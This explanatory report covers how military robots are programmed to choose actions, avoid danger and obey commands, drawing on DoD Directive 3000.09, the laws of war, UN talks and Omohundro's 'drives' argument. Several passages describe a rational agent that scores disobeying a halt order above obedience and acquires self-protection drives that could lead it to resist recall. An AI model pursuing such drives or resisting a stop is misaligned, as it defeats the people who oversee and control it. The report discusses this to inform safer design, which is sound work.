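# Programming military robots to make rational decisions, avoid danger and follow human commands

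## The three demands on a battlefield robot

A military robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and acts, making at least some of its decisions on board. This is close to the definition in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study by Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. By their definition, a remote-controlled toy car is not a robot, but a Predator drone is, because it handles some of its own navigation even though a crew on the ground controls it. According to news reports that Lin and colleagues cite, the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan by 2007, and these had neutralised some 10,000 improvised bombs.

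Armies want a battlefield robot to choose well among its possible actions, to keep itself and the people around it safe, and to obey its human commanders. Suppose a commander orders a supply robot to take water and medical stores to a platoon along a road that enemy guns are shelling. Choosing well means weighing the platoon's need against the chance of losing the load. Avoiding danger might mean waiting under cover or taking a longer track through the woods, and it also means not running over the soldiers and villagers who use the road. Following the order means taking the road now, and stopping if the commander changes the order.

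A human driver settles such conflicts with judgement and, if there is time, a call on the radio. For a robot, someone must either settle them beforehand in software or write a rule for the robot to apply when they arise. The operator runs the robot, and the commander answers for its use.

### Choosing by expected utility

The standard rule for choosing well comes from economics. The designer first writes a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the designer wants more. An action can usually lead to several outcomes, so the robot multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

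expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome, given the action) × (utility of that outcome)

In this report, a rational agent is a system that picks the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs. Its beliefs are just the probabilities it assigns. A machine can be perfectly rational in this sense while pursuing a foolish goal.

Invented numbers can illustrate this for the supply robot. Each route has two possible outcomes: the load arrives, or the robot and its load are lost. Arrival by the direct road is worth 100, and loss is worth −50. The robot has a 70% chance of getting through on the road, so that route's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55. The track through the woods is safer, with a 90% chance, but slower, so arrival that way is worth only 80. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−50) = 67, and the robot takes the track. Now suppose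 the platoon has wounded who cannot wait, and the designer values a late arrival at only 50. The track's expected utility falls to 40, and the robot takes the road. The robot calculates the same way in both cases, and its choice changes only because the designer gave a late arrival a lower value.

The function above has no term for villagers, so a rational agent that used it would give no weight to hitting a villager's cart, provided the load still arrived. Such a gap between what the designers wrote down and what they wanted is a specification error.

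The function also has no term for obedience. If a halted robot scores zero because it delivers nothing, then driving on by the road after an order to halt scores higher than obeying whenever the chance of arrival exceeds one in three. Nobody intended this ranking, and whether the robot could act on it depends on how the engineers wired the halt, since a switch that cuts power to the motors works regardless of the utility function.

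A rational agent also acquires instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach another goal. The supply robot needs a charged battery, working wheels and a clear road, and it needs to stay switched on. A designer doesn't have to list these things for a rational agent to pursue them. They follow from the goal of delivering the load, just as wanting to catch a train gives a person a reason to find their keys.

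### Who selects the target

The most important decision for an armed robot is which targets to attack, and the US military classifies its weapons by whether a person or the machine makes that decision. The definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a single target or a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The weapon may find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot, so long as the operator selects which ones to engage.

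An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* selects its own targets while a person watches. The operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The definition doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although some readers assume from the name that it does.

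All three categories cover only weapons. An unarmed supply robot falls outside the directive no matter how autonomously it drives, although its designers face much the same problem of making it choose rationally, avoid danger and follow commands. The directive's wording may also change. In June 2026, the president ordered an update within 90 days through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

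In practice, it can be hard to tell which category a weapon belongs to. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, and a weapon that works that way is semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, concludes that the category depends on what a military lets the machine do as well as on what the machine can do. That seems right, and it makes a robot's fitness harder to judge, because new orders can move a weapon from one category to another without any change to its hardware.

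Full autonomy also predates the current debate about it. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could already detect and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s and that arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The Harpy was an exception. Until now, people have operated most military robots remotely, over a radio or cable link, while the machine did some of the driving or flying. In 2008 Lin and colleagues judged most, if not all, of the robots then in use or under development to be "semi-autonomous at best", using the term more loosely than the directive does. Remote control has hardly limited the effectiveness of such machines. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, and says they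 let forces strike remotely with less risk to pilots and aircrews.

### Why militaries want more autonomy

Militaries have three main reasons to give up remote control, even though it works well, and the war in Ukraine has made the first one urgent.

Remote control needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam by drowning the signal in noise. A drone that can only obey its pilot is then useless or lost. Engineers have responded by moving functions on board, because the machine must make any decisions still needed after the link is gone. Just Security recounts that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its own flight path after losing the signal. The Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, seems to go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and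 it can reportedly select and engage targets where no radio control is possible. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from the other side in the war.

Speed is the second reason. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro collected official statements of it in a set of slides, Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014). A 2010 US Air Force report promised an advantage over "adversaries who are limited to human planning and decision speeds". A 2011 Defense Department report on ground robots gave supervised autonomy as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. This argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where a person may have only seconds to respond, and weak for a supply robot, which can usually wait for an answer.

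The third reason is a shortage of people. If every drone needs its own pilot, a force can use only as many drones at once as it has pilots, and the Pentagon wants cheap drones in large numbers. It is therefore seeking software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, meant to let one operator control many unmanned vehicles of different makes. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a competition for it in January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards. Evaluators test each entry live and check whether it lightens the operator's workload. The software is meant to let a commander state the effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, then turn them into machine action. An operator with twenty vehicles cannot make every decision for each of them,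 so the vehicles have to make the smaller choices themselves, and somebody has to decide beforehand which choices those are.

None of these reasons requires a machine that selects its own human targets. Jamming and the shortage of operators are first of all reasons to build robots that can navigate, avoid obstacles and continue a task alone. But each function a robot takes over transfers a decision from a person to the robot, which then needs a rule for making it.

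### Omohundro's argument

In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, published in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in July 2014, Omohundro argued in three steps that these pressures lead to danger.

Military and economic competition pushes designers to develop autonomous systems rapidly, because whoever acts faster and smarter tends to win. Designers want these systems to make the best possible decisions, so they build them to act approximately as rational agents. But rational agents, whatever their goal, tend to acquire the same few instrumental goals, which Omohundro calls "drives": to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and be efficient. Nobody adds these drives on purpose, and they lead to harmful behaviour unless the design is very careful.

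The second step needs some defence, since engineers can build a robot without ever writing a utility function. Omohundro (2013) defends it in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, a blog post drawn from the preprint. He takes the designers of a missile-defence system as his example and appeals to a result from economics that an agent must sometimes behave inconsistently if no utility function can represent its choices. An inconsistent supply robot might prefer the road to the track, the track to waiting, and waiting to the road, and so never get anywhere. Omohundro argues that designers will want to remove such faults where lives depend on the system, and that the more they remove, the closer the system comes to maximising expected utility.

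The third step is the controversial one. Omohundro (2008) had already described such drives, including one towards self-improvement, and the 2014 paper ties them to the arms race. He claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. The blog post *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that a drive is a tendency the system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it, so a designer can in principle supply the contradiction. He also grants, in a post on his site Self-Aware Systems, that a few odd goals escape the argument, such as the goal of turning oneself off, and he denies that the argument is a reason not to build autonomous systems. Another 2013 post, *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, proposes starting with limited systems that engineers can mathematically prove safe, and using those to build more powerful ones.

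Tucker (2014) presented the paper to readers of the defence news site Defense One in *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising*, a headline that overstated the argument. A year later, in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) asked readers of the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* to consider goal-driven agents "becoming an adversary instead of a tool".

It is less clear how far the argument applies to an actual battlefield robot. It is a deduction from the theory of rational choice, and it holds only for machines that resemble the agents in that theory. A supply vehicle with a route planner, a separate collision brake and a radio receiver that can cut the motor does not resemble them much. Armies also want obedience as well as performance, and a robot that resisted recall would be a poor weapon. Still, the argument points to a risk of success that is easy to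 miss. As a robot gets better at pursuing a goal across all the actions open to it, it matters more whether that goal includes letting people stop it.

### The position in late 2026

The pressure in Omohundro's first step now has an organisation behind it. On September 30, 2026, in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply autonomous and robotic systems to the whole US military. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services for one region or task. On the same day, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a team to set up the command within a year. Owen West, until then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team as chief executive, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL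 senior chief, is chief operating officer.

A memo that the two men issued on November 30 sets deadlines of December 31, 2026 for talks with Congress on the command's legal powers, January 7, 2027 for a commander nominee, and October 1, 2027 for initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

As of early December 2026, the command remains a plan, and accounts differ on what creating it would require. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish one under existing law if he notifies Congress, although the commander would need Senate confirmation and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has included a similar command in its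 defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The prospects look worse in the House, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The services have not waited for the outcome. On October 1 the Army ordered new autonomous formations, including supply units, and it wants faster fielding of resupply watercraft and other autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. The robot on the shelled road therefore resembles something the Army intends to buy.

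Specifying or judging such a robot is best done in order, starting with policy and law, which determine what the robot may do. Engineers have to turn these into requirements that can be tested. Next come the rule by which the robot makes decisions and the means of keeping it and others out of danger. A robot with a good decision rule may still have reason to resist being stopped, so designers need to understand why before they try to build one that accepts a halt. They then have to settle whose orders count, which orders the robot should refuse, and what it should do when the communication link fails or nobody has time to answer. Only then can testers determine whether the robot meets its requirements and how much confidence the evidence supports.

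## Turning policy and law into design requirements

Besides defining the three categories of weapon, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lists the properties an armed robot must have before American forces may use it. The supply robot is exempt while it is unarmed. But suppose the Army mounts a gun on it to shoot down drones that attack vehicles on the shelled road. A drone in its final dive leaves no time to ask permission, so the gun picks its own targets and fires, while an operator some kilometres away watches a screen and can stop the gun. The supply robot is now an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and its designers must meet the directive's requirements.

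Designers will find almost no numbers in the policy. The same text covers homing missiles, ship defences and armed drones, so most clauses only name a property, and designers must work out how much of it a particular weapon needs.

### The directive, clause by clause

The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. As Just Security recounts, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on where the weapon operates. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. A designer therefore has to justify the level of human judgment case by case.

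The limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version of this clause mentioned only time. For the gun, the limits might be thirty minutes and a circle around the vehicle. But the circle moves with the vehicle, so it may contain only open road now and include a village ten minutes later. The designers therefore also need to set a boundary that stays fixed on the map.

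The 2023 text dropped the 2012 version's clause on lost communications, which forbade a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform to select and engage new targets by itself when it lost contact with its operator. Much of that duty survives indirectly. A semi-autonomous weapon may, by definition, engage only what an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. The department also counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and designers must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. And a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must break off if the link is dead, because it cannot get an operator's input. It would still be wise to make the lost-link behaviour a separate requirement, because testers may overlook a duty they can infer only by reading three clauses together.

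The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The department's definition of an operator-supervised weapon implies a deadline for deactivation, though the department sets none explicitly, because the operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the gun can destroy the wrong aircraft in two seconds and the operator needs five to notice the mistake and send the command, the operator cannot prevent the loss, even if the stop button works as designed.

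The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department expressly rejects the reading that a weapon should reach the lowest possible risk by never firing. Somebody must therefore decide how many friendly drones the gun may hit for each enemy drone it would otherwise miss. The software will include that decision as a threshold, whether or not anyone has discussed it.

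### Why nobody has to be in the loop

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains this in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) as an informed human decision before the use of force. That decision can come some time before the weapon finds its target. Many people, including Pentagon officials, believe US policy requires a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Horowitz calls this a myth. The phrase appears nowhere in the directive, and he says the omission was intentional.

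Horowitz's first example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, which engages them faster than a human could. Horowitz finds human judgment both in the commander's decision to authorise the system to protect the ship and in the operator's decision to switch modes. His second example is an imagined air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and from then on nobody can overrule it. Horowitz sees no difference in principle between this missile and today's radar-guided missiles, which also find their targets after launch, though with a less capable seeker.

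The text supports his claim about the loop. His account is less clear about how old a judgment may be before it stops counting, which matters far more for a robot that patrols all day than for a missile that flies for a minute. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not settle whether the swarm may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the swarm then breaks the law, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

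The imagined missile is also hard to reconcile with another part of the directive, the department's AI principles. The department adopted these in 2020, so the 2012 version does not contain them. They include being able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is impossible for a missile in flight that has no link. Stopping further launches of that type of missile might satisfy the principle, but a designer who relies on this reading should get the lawyers to agree to it early.

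### The two senior reviews

Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, on top of the checks that every weapon goes through. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

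Officials ask similar questions at both reviews but require stronger evidence at the second. Before development, they verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within their limits and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that plans for testing exist. Before fielding, they check that trained people have demonstrated this judgment with the actual interface, and that realistic tests have included possible enemy actions. They also check that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data and use. A preliminary legal review comes before the first approval and a full one before the second. Horowitz stresses that research, experiments and prototyping need no senior review, because the first one takes place only at the start of formal development.

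The gun on the supply robot would probably be exempt from both reviews. The department exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, if they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). The department added this exemption in 2023. The 2012 policy exempted only weapons defending installations and platforms with people in them, so the same gun would have needed senior approval.

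However, the designers could easily lose the exemption. If they let the gun fire at soldiers who approach the vehicle, it no longer targets only materiel. If it keeps choosing targets after the link fails, it is hard to call it operator-supervised. A combatant commander may not modify the gun in either way without senior approval. An approved weapon also needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. For a robot whose software changes every few weeks, someone has to judge whether each update is substantial.

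The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

### What changed in 2026

Designers cannot count on the 2023 text staying the same. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 5, 2026 allowed 90 days for an update. That period ended on September 3, and there is no evidence that the department has issued one. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and Vincent's December 2 report on the Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention one. The department may have issued an update without announcing it, since the Pentagon revised another important document in April without telling the public.

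That document was its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to attack. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV, says that a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The chapter is a forecast and changes no requirement in the directive. It suggests, however, that the people who write targeting procedures expect operators to monitor more and initiate less, and an interface built for approving shots one at a time may not suit that job well.

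A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well describe current practice, but the written policy requires less human control, and the department could change its practice without amending the directive.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurried update a week after the president ordered it. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American troops. The letter's most original point is that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, to make the host country restrict American bases or overflights. The designers of the supply robot's gun must therefore consider an opponent who wants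 it to fire at the wrong target, as well as one who wants to keep it from firing.

The pressure to approve weapons faster already affects guns like this one. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth signed a memo on September 28 calling for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. With ten days for a review, reviewers will depend heavily on the evidence designers give them.

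### What the law of armed conflict requires

A revised directive could loosen the department's own procedures, but it could not release American forces from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes that law's three main rules. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants. Proportionality means avoiding civilian harm that is excessive compared with the attack's expected military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to protect civilians.

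The law imposes these duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", according to GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The commander who sends a robot, rather than the robot itself, can commit a war crime. The designer has to give that commander a machine that can be used lawfully and enough knowledge to use it that way.

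Distinction looks most like an ordinary engineering problem, since engineers can measure how often a sensor confuses one object with another, but its difficulty depends on the target. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine proving that a weapon can accurately attack ships or planes than proving that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. A warship keeps its shape, but a farmer with a shovel can look like a soldier with a rifle, and a soldier who surrenders becomes unlawful to attack even though his uniform stays the same. The drone gun has the easier task, although it still has to tell an enemy drone from a friendly one or from a journalist's camera.

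Proportionality is much harder to delegate. A utility function would need to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, and there is no agreed way to do so. The advantage of shooting down a particular drone also depends on the commander's plan, most of which the robot does not know. It is more practical for the commander to make the judgment beforehand, for a place and period in which little can change, and for the robot to stay within those limits. For example, the commander can accept that bullets and wreckage will fall on an empty road, but refuse to switch the gun on over a market.

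Precaution supports the same design. The experts' draft would forbid using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also recommends that states make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself. The system should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time. The gun may therefore learn to track drones better between missions, if someone reviews the result, but a hard constraint must keep it from widening its definition of a target during a mission.

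### The talks in Geneva

The experts worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, they adopted by consensus a final set of elements for a possible agreement. Austria said that last-minute changes by a few delegations had removed important paragraphs, according to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The draft quoted above dates from December 2025, so designers should treat its measures as a guide to what states have discussed and check them against the final wording.

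The review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the result. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, proposed starting negotiations on rules, but they failed because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and any one of them can block an agreement. The conference instead allowed two more years of talks, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules states suggest in that time could be legally binding or optional. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, or to "elaborate" one, according to the Associated Press report carried as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

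Reports differ somewhat on which states opposed binding rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, says around 100 countries favour such rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, blames Russia for deliberate obstruction but describes the United States as reluctant to accept a binding protocol and willing to seek a compromise. It adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

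Supporters of a binding rule argue that general law does not resolve the problems these weapons create. The person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, when, or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this unpredictability a challenge to the rules that protect civilians, and the UN human rights office worries about who will be held responsible for mistakes. The office also warns that weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Austria said at the preparatory meeting that, without common rules, each country will interpret the law for itself.

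Russia replied at the same meeting that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. It also claimed, without offering evidence, that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. A more practical objection is that a treaty would be hard to verify, since new orders or software can make a weapon autonomous without visibly changing its hardware. States could avoid the consensus rule by agreeing on a treaty elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008, but the major military powers might not join.

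The law applies, as Russia says and the experts' draft affirms, but this does not answer Austria, because engineers cannot work out from a commander's duty to avoid excessive harm how long a gun may run unattended. Whether a treaty would help depends on its wording. The experts' measures are mostly things states "should" do and contain no numbers, so making them binding would give the gun's designers only slightly more guidance than the directive does. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous systems. Engineers could turn the ban on targeting people into a specification fairly easily, but they would have the same problem with "meaningfully" as with "appropriate".

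### From "appropriate human judgment" to a test

Until there is agreement on more precise rules, the gun's designers have to break the phrase down into requirements themselves. Three requirements cover much of what the department and the UN experts seem to want. The numbers below are invented, and a real programme would have to justify its own.

*Before enabling automatic fire, the operator understands what the gun will do.* Testers show twenty trained operators the real interface and thirty situations, some with friendly drones, some near the edge of the permitted area and some just after the time limit. The operators say whether the gun would fire, and at least 95% of their answers must be correct. This does not test whether the operators decide well. An operator may correctly predict that the gun will fire over a crowded market and switch it on anyway. Testing in a quiet room also fails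 to reveal automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which is likely to grow over weeks in which the gun makes no mistakes.

*The gun fires only at aircraft, only inside an area marked on the map, and for no more than thirty minutes after each authorisation.* Testers check this by letting the time run out in the middle of an engagement, flying targets across the boundary and jamming the satellite navigation. The gun fails if it fires a single shot outside the limits. A gun that passes can still do harm inside them, where a medical drone may appear or people may walk into the field below. The test also doesn't show whether the commander drew the area sensibly, because a gun can stay within a boundary that includes a school.

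*The gun must stop firing within one second of the operator's stop order, and the screen must confirm that it has stopped.* Testers give the order at random moments, over good and poor links, and cut the link altogether to check that the gun then stops by itself. These tests don't show whether the operator would have known there was a reason to stop. An operator may not use even a perfect stop button if the screen shows friendly and enemy drones as the same red triangle, or if the operator is watching ten other vehicles.

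A designer could close some of these gaps with further requirements, such as different symbols for uncertain targets or a limit on the number of vehicles per operator. But these would test only whether people have the opportunity to exercise judgment. Finding out whether they exercise it well requires testing the people themselves, and here the directive makes the armed services responsible rather than the engineers. The services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment well.

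## Writing the rule by which the robot decides

Requirements such as a time limit or a boundary on the map restrict what a robot may do but still leave many permitted actions. When three drones approach at once, the supply robot's gun needs a rule for which one to shoot at first, or whether to save its ammunition. Omohundro describes a similar choice in missile defence, where the software of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, decides when to launch interceptor missiles.

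Software designed to prevent harm from incoming missiles has to weigh the expected harm from each one against the cost of intercepting it. Each interception uses two interceptors at $50,000 apiece (Omohundro's figures, from 2013) and sometimes fails. The incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. A utility function measures harm and cost on the same scale so that the software can compare them.

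### The formula for a rational action

Missile defence involves a series of choices, because every launch leaves fewer interceptors for the next rocket. Omohundro's formula therefore covers a sequence of n moments. At each moment t, the system receives a sensor reading Sₜ and then takes an action Aₜ. In slightly tidied notation, the rational action is:

Aₜᴿ = argmax over Aₜ of Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) × P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁ᴿ, …, Aₙᴿ)

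- U(S₁, …, Sₙ) is the utility of a complete history of sensor readings, from the first moment to the last.
- P(… | …) is the probability of that history, given the actions already taken, the action under consideration now, and rational choices at every later moment.
- Σ adds up utility times probability over every possible sequence of future readings.
- "argmax over Aₜ" means the action that makes this sum largest, and Aₜᴿ is the name for that action.

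This is the expected-utility rule used to choose the supply robot's route, extended over time. It also covers learning, since earlier readings change the probabilities of later ones. For example, if the last four rockets from one launch site fell short, the next probably will too.

The utility function in this formula applies to sensor readings rather than to the world. If a rocket kills someone and no sensor registers the death, the score stays the same.

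No computer can calculate the formula exactly for a realistic problem. The straightforward method takes on the order of n × sⁿ × aⁿ steps, where n is the number of moments planned ahead, s the number of possible readings and a the number of possible actions. A very simple system with ten possible readings and five actions, planning twenty moments ahead, would need about 2 × 10³⁵ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about six billion years.

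Engineers therefore use approximations. The software can plan only a few moments ahead and roughly estimate the value of whatever comes later. It can also group similar situations, or sample some possible futures instead of adding them all up. Engineers can also do the calculation beforehand and program the result as a simple reaction, such as launching an interceptor whenever the predicted impact point lies inside a town. Omohundro calls a system "rationally shaped" if it comes as close to the rational action as its computing resources allow. With few resources, such a system has fixed responses. With more, it learns, remembers particular episodes and eventually deliberates. He argues that sufficiently powerful systems of this kind still acquire the drives of fully rational agents.

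Approximation also makes faults harder to diagnose. If a robot makes a bad choice, either its utility function is wrong or it failed to find the action that the function ranks highest. More computing power can fix a poor search, but it makes a wrong utility function more dangerous.

### When an interception pays

Suppose a rocket has probability p of hitting something valuable, such a hit would do $5 million of harm, and a pair of interceptors stops a rocket 90% of the time. The $5 million and 90% figures are assumptions, and only the $100,000 price of the pair comes from Omohundro.

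expected cost of holding fire = p × $5,000,000

expected cost of firing = $100,000 + p × 0.1 × $5,000,000

Firing is cheaper when p × 0.9 × $5,000,000 is more than $100,000, or when p, the chance of a harmful hit, exceeds about 2.2%. The software can therefore ignore a rocket with a 1% chance of a harmful hit and should fire at one with a 5% chance. Thresholds like this are common in practice because they reduce a large calculation to a single comparison.

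The threshold depends heavily on the assumed harm:

| Assumed harm of a hit | Firing pays when the chance of a harmful hit exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | never |
| $500,000 | 22% |
| $5 million | 2.2% |
| $50 million | 0.22% |

Engineers can measure the success rate on a test range and get the price of an interceptor from an invoice. They cannot get the $5 million figure in either way, because it includes the value of the people inside the building. Whoever enters the figure is putting a price on those people's lives, perhaps without realizing it.

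So far the calculation assumes that the battery can always get more interceptors. Now suppose it has only one pair left. Before the next delivery there is a 40% chance of another rocket, which would have a 50% chance of doing $5 million of harm. Firing at that later rocket would save 0.5 × 0.9 × $5,000,000 − $100,000 = $2.15 million on average. Since there is only a 40% chance that it comes, keeping the pair is worth $860,000. Firing now therefore has to save $960,000 rather than $100,000, and the threshold rises from 2.2% to about 21%. The software should not fire at a rocket with a 10% chance of hitting the town, even though the expected harm is half a million dollars.

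An operator watching this might well think the system has failed. The decision is correct given the numbers, but the 40% is a guess about what the enemy will do, and an enemy can exploit it. The enemy could empty the battery before the real attack by firing cheap rockets that seem just dangerous enough to shoot at.

### Leaving people out

Suppose next that a camp of displaced people stands beside the town but isn't on the map of registered buildings that the designers used to calculate harm. A rocket approaches with a 60% chance of hitting the camp and a 1% chance of hitting a warehouse in the town. If the camp counted the same as the warehouse, the chance of a harmful hit would be 61%, and the battery would fire. Working from the map, the software correctly calculates a 1% chance, so the battery doesn't fire and the software records a saving of $100,000.

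Leaving people out of a utility function deprives them of protection and, worse, makes a system that maximises the function shift risk onto them whenever this saves something that does count. Suppose the battery can intercept another rocket at either of two points. At one, the wreckage would fall on the edge of the town, with an expected harm of $20,000. At the other, it would fall on the camp, with an expected harm of $200,000. The software chooses the camp because it counts the harm there as zero.

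In a post about harmful systems, Omohundro calls a system "simplistic" if it causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw, and "sloppy" if its designers meant it to be safe but designed it incorrectly. The missile battery is simplistic if nobody thought of the camp, and sloppy if somebody entered the wrong coordinates for it. Checking the software against its specification might reveal the wrong coordinates, but not that the specification should have mentioned a camp.

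### Costs and hard constraints

Once the designers know about the people they left out, they can protect those people by adding a penalty for harming them to the utility function. Alternatively, they can impose a hard constraint, which the robot may not break however much utility it would gain. The robot then discards every forbidden action first and picks the remaining action with the highest utility.

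The gun on the supply robot shows the difference. Suppose that shooting down an attacking drone saves a load worth 100 points, that hitting a person in the field below carries a penalty of 1,000, and that firing has a 5% chance of hitting someone. The expected penalty is 50, so the robot fires. The designers find this unacceptable and raise the penalty to 5,000. The expected penalty is now 250, so the robot does not fire. The following week, the robot carries blood worth 300 points to a field hospital, and it fires over the same field at the same risk because the load is worth more than the expected penalty.

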